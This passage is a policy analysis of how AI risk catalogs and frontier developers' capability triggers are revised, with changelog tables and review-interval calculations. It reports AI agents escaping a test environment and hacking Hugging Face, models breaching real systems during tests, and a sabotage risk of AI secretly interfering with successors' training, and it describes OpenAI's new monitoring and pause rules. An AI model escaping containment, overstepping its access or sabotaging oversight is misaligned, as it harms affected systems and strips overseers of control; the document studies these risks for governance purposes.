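Nine subdomains, or 38%, are therefore supported only by argument or by evidence other than the incident studies. The risks they describe can still be real. For example, the Amazon Q case clearly belongs with security attacks, and ATLAS has dozens of case studies, so the incident studies missed a risk that another catalog covered well.

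The comparison starts from MIT's subdomains and looks for matching incidents, so it can't find incidents that fit no subdomain. A more informative test would sample incidents from after August 2024 and try to place each one in the 23 original subdomains, with "no category fits" as an option. This would show whether real events are outgrowing the list, whereas the saturation test only compares the list with other people's lists.

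The number of incidents measures danger no better than the number of risks does, because it depends on what journalists cover and how many people use AI. A hundred reports of the same kind of fake video would raise the number of incidents by a hundred without adding a new risk to the list.

### Rules, changelogs and submissions

Each catalog of AI attacks or risks does well on some parts of the checklist for a living catalog and badly on others.

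| Catalog | Admission rule | Public changelog | Outside submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | The attack has at least worked in research, and a label gives the level of evidence | Release notes name the additions | Anyone can propose techniques, defences and case studies |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | A document classifies AI risks in general | Dated versions, with a record of every document accepted or rejected | A public form and email |
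| OWASP's AI lists | Experts judge the risk to be among the ten most important | A new edition replaces the old one | Volunteers can join the project |

ATLAS has the best rule for measuring change because its labels separate attacks from research. The rule is weaker for the period before September 2025, when the labels didn't exist.

OWASP reuses its codes, as MITRE did with TA0005. LLM02 meant Insecure Output Handling in the 2023 edition and means Sensitive Information Disclosure in the 2025 edition, so a company that labels its security tests with these codes also has to note the edition.

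MIT keeps a public record of the documents it rejects, which is unusual and lets outsiders check whether its rules kept out something new. The team accepted 22 of the 44 documents people suggested from May 2024 to March 2025 (50%), and 9 of 78 from then until December 2025 (12%). The drop might mean that few suitable documents were left to find, which would be another sign of saturation, or that more people were suggesting unsuitable ones. The record should make it possible to tell which.

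Keeping the MIT AI Risk Repository current has been harder. Slattery and colleagues planned to update it every quarter in 2025 but released two updates that year. They now describe a twice-yearly review. The project's guide to its website includes other work from April 2026, but the latest repository version it lists is version 4, from December 2025. They acknowledge that the repository depends on continued institutional support, and they promise to say on the website if it becomes a static archive.

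## Whether capability triggers can be updated like a catalog

OpenAI called its first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a "living document", and Anthropic uses the same phrase in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Both companies revise these documents as they learn more about their models, much as MITRE revises ATT&CK. But the frameworks list capability triggers, which are only useful if they are in place before a model does serious damage, whereas MITRE can wait for evidence of an attack before adding it to ATT&CK.

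### Astra and the Critical cyber trigger

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this conclusion to internal tests and expert assessments. Critical is the level above High in the company's framework. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* describes the trigger in terms of two abilities: finding and exploiting new security flaws, and planning and carrying out a detailed, novel attack, both with little or no human involvement.

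After the August finding, but before it was certain that Astra met the trigger, OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. On 1 September, 25 days later, it concluded that Astra met the trigger, the first of its models to do so (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president who oversees safety work, said the extra safeguards may "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work".

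All this evidence came from tests, and no criminal had used the model, but later results suggest that the concern was reasonable. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber in November. It also reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

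### How three developers have revised their triggers

The table shows when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind added, dropped or redefined triggers and risk categories. It leaves out Anthropic's versions 2.2 and 3.2, which changed neither. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "AI research trigger" is the ability to automate AI development or speed it up dramatically.

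| Framework | Date | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta | 18 December 2023 | First list, which included persuasion | |
| OpenAI, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | Persuasion dropped, three categories kept | A sharper focus on the risks that matter most |
| OpenAI, separate governance framework | May 2026 | Levels for cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control | Compliance with Californian and European rules |
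| Anthropic, 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First list | |
| Anthropic, 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Autonomous replication reduced from a trigger to a checkpoint; AI research trigger added | The replication level was too low to need stronger safeguards; automated research could outpace risk assessment |
| Anthropic, 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Trigger added for helping state weapons programmes; AI research trigger split in two | To clarify which capabilities need more than the current safeguards |
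| Anthropic, 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Sabotage added; chemical and biological weapons split into novel and non-novel; radiological and nuclear weapons dropped; one AI research trigger instead of two | Ambiguous triggers, slow government action, and safeguards that one company cannot achieve alone |
| Anthropic, 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | AI research trigger reworded | Readers had found it unclear |
| Anthropic, 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Novel weapons trigger reworded | To match the threat more closely |
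| Anthropic, 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research trigger reworded again | It had "proven difficult to operationalize" |
| Google DeepMind, 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First list: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research | |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Deceptive alignment added, meaning a model that hides its real aims | None in the list of versions |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Harmful manipulation added | To identify the threats that need the strictest handling |
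| Google DeepMind, 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Lower "tracked" levels added for CBRN and for stealth; misalignment merged with AI research | To catch significant risks below the critical levels |

The three companies disagree about what belongs on the list. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a trigger for harmful manipulation, which it still calls exploratory. OpenAI has since set levels for harmful manipulation too, but in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators, and not in its Preparedness Framework.

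Companies disagree about cyberattacks in the same way. Anthropic removed its references to cyber operations in February 2026, and less than six months later OpenAI added safeguards under its cyber trigger. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had been assessing this capability but had never made it a formal category. They suggest the company may have decided that cyberattacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

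Anthropic's AI research trigger has changed most often. The company added it in October 2024 and changed it four times in the next 21 months. The current version partly depends on AI progress reaching double its normal pace, with automated research as a plausible cause. Anthropic gives an example. If better algorithms and more computing power normally bring a nine-fold gain in a year, a year at double pace would bring two such gains:

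> gain in a year at double pace = 9 × 9 = 81-fold

The July revision considered a harder case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so overall progress stays level. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the trigger. Comparing the two lists of triggers would show no change in July, even though the decision affects which future models meet the trigger.

### The argument against listing after use

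The revisions show that developers can change their triggers. They do not show that ATT&CK is a good model for deciding what to add. The argument against copying it has four steps:

1. MITRE lists a behaviour after attackers have used it.
2. This is tolerable because the first victims' losses are limited and other defenders can learn from them.
3. A capability trigger has to work before a harm that may be irreversible.
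4. Listing after use is therefore not enough for capability triggers.

MITRE now admits a technique only if real attackers have used it, but its older rule allowed exceptions. Waiting for an attack is therefore an editorial choice that other catalogs don't have to copy. AI developers have mostly chosen not to wait. OpenAI's Critical cyber trigger, for example, was in force for more than a year before any of its models reached it.

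The claim about limited losses fits many ordinary intrusions. A company that falls for ClickFix can usually clean the infected computers and reset its passwords. But attackers don't stop after the first victims, and the median listing lag in the small sample was nearly fourteen months. Suppose a new technique hits 20 companies a month and costs each of them $50,000:

> losses before listing = 20 × $50,000 × 14 = $14 million

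A catalog entry might not have prevented all of these losses, but they are large enough for the delay to matter. They are still limited, because each company's loss is separate and most companies recover. Some attacks are worse. Destroying energy companies' data in December, as attackers did in Poland, could leave people without heating, and a catalog entry in April would not help them. Others can also learn from an attack only if it is made public, and most victims publish nothing. Waiting to list attacks until they have been used is therefore only partly tolerable, even for the attacks in ATT&CK.

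How irreversible the harm would be depends on the trigger. Anthropic's trigger for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic, so learning from the first case would come far too late. Its sabotage category covers AI systems that secretly interfere with the training or testing of their successors. Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed, in which case there would be no incident report to learn from.

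Other triggers leave more room for recovery. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google recommends only moderate security for models that reach its cyber trigger, because defenders could automate their own work and society could adapt after a theft. It gives a similar reason for manipulation, where harm builds up more slowly. OpenAI has tried to include this distinction in its rules for which risks to track. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, one of its five criteria is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. If OpenAI applies this criterion strictly, it would be too late to add any of the triggers on its list after someone had used the capability to cause harm.

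So the argument is sound for the worst harms, but it counts only against ATT&CK's admission rule. Version numbers, changelogs, permanent IDs and outside submissions would work just as well for a list of capabilities that nobody has misused.

### Adding a trigger before the harm

A developer could add a trigger as soon as someone has demonstrated a dangerous capability. MITRE's ATLAS already includes laboratory demonstrations, and uses maturity labels to separate them from real attacks. Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment.

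Demonstrations are often inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) says its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't establish that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

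Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. A rule that applies only after a capability has been demonstrated therefore also requires safe test environments.

Companies can also learn from incidents short of catastrophe. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This is the kind of learning the second step of the argument describes, and it worked between direct competitors. But it depended on disclosure and on the first incident being recoverable, and nobody can count on a warning of that kind before a pandemic.

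A third approach is to require developers to look for risks that aren't on their lists, as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the code is one way to show that they do. The code names four risks that signatories must always consider: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also search for others, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The four levels in OpenAI's governance framework match the four named risks exactly, which probably explains why manipulation reappeared there.

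The code also requires a review of the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if there is good reason to think it has become inadequate. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Google's framework includes a yearly review, worded much like the code's, and a promise to keep assessing whether other areas could produce severe risks. In 2023, OpenAI planned a process for identifying unknown risks, according to a summary of its beta framework (OpenAI (2023)).

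Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has searched seriously for risks. To help them judge, a developer could publish the risks it considered and rejected, with the date and reason for each decision, much as the MIT AI Risk Repository keeps a public record of rejected documents. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework does part of this by listing "Research Categories" for risks that don't yet qualify for tracking. Publishing the evidence that would move a risk between this list and the tracked categories would make the decisions easier to check.

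*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related criticism of the decision to drop persuasion. It argues that a developer needs to track a risk long before it becomes a problem, and that society-wide measures can't replace this tracking for the most extreme forms of persuasion. This criticism seems right, because keeping a category takes little work if no model is near its trigger. A long list of categories would take more, because each one needs tests and people to run them.

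### OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face incident shows how a developer revises its rules in response to an event. OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted the work piece by piece. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

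OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out new requirements on 18 August, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added more on 18 November.

| | Before the incident | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Mainly internal use of the most capable models and their largest training runs | Most internal and external use, including all internal use with tools |
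| Internet access in frontier training | Possible for some work | No live access |
| Evidence that models behave as intended | Weaker requirements | Stronger evidence throughout training, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a risk is acceptable |
| Safety reviews | Centred on the Preparedness Framework | One before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release |

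OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they have to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used by the work it monitors.

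None of this required a new capability trigger. The models that attacked Hugging Face were below the Critical level, since Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach it, was not involved. The framework already covered cyberattacks, so a search for missing categories would not have found the weakness, which was in where OpenAI applied its safeguards. Its monitoring did not cover some training and testing in which a model could do damage.

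OpenAI changed its practices within weeks but has taken longer to revise its Preparedness Framework. In August it promised a revision that would cover training as well as release. It was still using the old High and Critical ratings in early November and had apparently not published the revision by 18 November. For a developer's own staff, the new practices matter more than the document, but outsiders have to piece the current rules together from announcements, which is harder than reading a numbered version with a changelog.

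### How far capabilities grow between reviews

An event can prompt a review, but the rules in Europe and California also set a maximum interval of one year. Whether a year is short enough depends on how fast models improve. One measure is the task horizon, which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses to track progress. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, its growth between reviews is:

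> growth between reviews = 2^(time between reviews ÷ doubling time)

The table uses doubling times of four months and 89 days. The second is METR's figure for the period since 2024, from *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

| Time between reviews | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 233 days, the average gap between Google DeepMind's versions | 3.8-fold | 6.1-fold |
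| 12 months | 8-fold | 17-fold |
| 582 days, from OpenAI's version 2 to 18 November 2026 | 27-fold | 93-fold |

With an eight-fold increase, models that could handle a one-hour task at one annual review could handle an eight-hour task at the next. To keep task length from more than doubling between reviews, a developer would have to review its framework every four months at the slower rate, or every 89 days at the faster one.

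Anthropic's first policy required a full set of tests every three months. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than well. Anthropic (2026) says one set of tests finished three days late because staff were improving their methods. At the four-month doubling rate, the longer interval raises growth between tests from 1.7-fold to 2.8-fold.

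An early warning can make up for a longer interval. Suppose a developer sets a trigger at tasks that take a person 40 hours and tests its models every six months:

> alert level, doubling every 4 months = 40 ÷ 2.83 = 14 hours
>
> alert level, doubling every 89 days = 40 ÷ 4.14 = 10 hours

If the developer starts preparing safeguards at the alert level, a model should not pass the trigger unnoticed before the next test. Google uses alert thresholds for this purpose and says it may adjust them or test more often if progress speeds up. Building the safeguards also takes time, so a real alert level should be lower than this calculation gives.

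The task horizon has serious limits as a guide to danger. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a model that fails half the time at a long task may be too unreliable to help an attacker, or may still be useful enough to be dangerous. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can confirm that the recent trend has continued. After calculating the 89-day figure, METR made a correction in March 2026 that reduced the values of recent models by up to 20%. Over the longer period from 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was about seven months. At that rate the horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year instead of eight-fold or 17-fold.

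More importantly, a list of triggers can stay current despite rapid growth. OpenAI's Critical cyber trigger was 504 days old when the company applied it to Astra, and it still described the model well. The calculation is better suited to deciding how often to test models against existing triggers. To find out how often the list needs new triggers, a developer would have to count the incidents and demonstrated capabilities that fit none of the existing ones, as in the frozen-version test for ATT&CK.

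### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Frequent revision is also risky, because a developer that can update its triggers can loosen them. A developer can save a great deal of money by removing a trigger that would delay its next model, whereas MITRE gains little by deleting an ATT&CK entry.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) began by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed this wording. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved several of the strongest safeguards, including security good enough to stop a state from stealing a model, into the second group.

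Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its models had come close to some triggers, but it was unclear whether they had crossed them, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had been slow to regulate. And a single company could not put some of the planned safeguards in place alone. Anthropic's example was protection against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report describes as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

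The timing supports the worry about loosening. On 10 February, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two AI research triggers, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. But it said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. If a model had crossed that trigger, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 replaced both triggers with a single one at roughly the higher level, which removed that requirement just as a model was getting close to the lower trigger.

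This case shows that when a company revises a trigger that one of its models is approaching, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting the trigger or avoiding an obligation. It doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the policy to avoid the obligation. Anthropic published a report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as the assessment, although no trigger required one. It also said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels.

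Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, were critical at first. They thought dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also noted that Anthropic would still set its own goals and judge its own progress. They argued that if the problem is a lack of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

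After a closer look, Williams and Freund became more positive. Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards, and its new Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain why it thinks it can go ahead. The old commitment was also weaker than it seemed. The first version let Anthropic relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but the second allowed this if a competitor was about to pass one of the triggers without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund also accept that a very burdensome trigger gives a company a reason not to admit that a model has reached it.

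A company should openly drop a promise it expects to break rather than leave it in place. That was a good reason for Anthropic to revise its policy, but not to make the decision alone.

### Ways to make loosening harder

Outside approval would address this most directly. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who appoint some of the company's directors. Since April 2026 the trust has had the power to approve the outside experts who review Risk Reports, but it can't veto a change to the policy. Google's framework goes to internal corporate bodies. A committee of the OpenAI foundation's board oversees some safety decisions. None of these arrangements gives an independent organisation the right to refuse a looser trigger.

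Anthropic could build on its existing rules for external review by asking the same reviewers to approve any removal or weakening of a trigger. These reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Waiting for approval would delay the company but would not make anyone less safe, since the stricter rule would stay in force. Finding reviewers would be a bigger problem than the delay, because Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations for this kind of work. Reviewers who get most of their income from AI companies would also find it difficult to reject a change.

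A public changelog is easier to introduce, and Anthropic's is the most detailed of the three. Its entry for version 2.0 explains about ten changes separately. The entry for version 3.0, a much bigger revision, has two sentences and a link to an article. Anthropic also lists marked-up comparisons with the previous text for several small updates, but not for version 3.0. Williams and Freund found that the new policy didn't explain why it dropped radiological and nuclear risks. A reader has to compare the two versions to notice that these risks were removed.

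A useful changelog for capability triggers would give the old and new wording and the reason for the change. Unlike ATT&CK's changelog, it would also need to name any current model that meets the old trigger or that the developer can't confidently place below it. In February 2026, it would have named Claude Opus 4.6. A changelog can't stop a company from loosening a trigger, but it would make the change much easier to notice.

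The strictest option is a rule that triggers can only tighten. It would make commitments more credible but also make mistakes permanent. Anthropic's first policy had a trigger for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. A year later the company concluded that the level it had chosen didn't justify the stronger safeguards. Under a one-way rule it would have had to apply them anyway. Developers who knew they could never correct a trigger would probably write vaguer or less demanding ones. People would also disagree about which changes count as tightening. Version 3.0, for example, added a sabotage category but removed the lower research trigger.

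Even if a trigger's text could only be tightened, companies would have other ways to loosen the trigger in practice. The Decoder reports that OpenAI can adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't rise. Google can take into account that similar models are already available with weaker protection. If a model reaches an alert threshold but is still far from the critical level, Google can also move the threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that 12 developers' policies explain how the company may update them, while only eight include conditions for halting development.

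One compromise would let a developer add or tighten a trigger at once, but require an independent reviewer's approval to remove or weaken one, or to relax its safeguards because of a competitor. The old wording would still apply to any model already close to the trigger. Under this rule, Anthropic could have added its sabotage category when it did, on 24 February 2026, but the lower research trigger would have stayed in force for Claude Opus 4.6 and its successors until a reviewer agreed to drop it.
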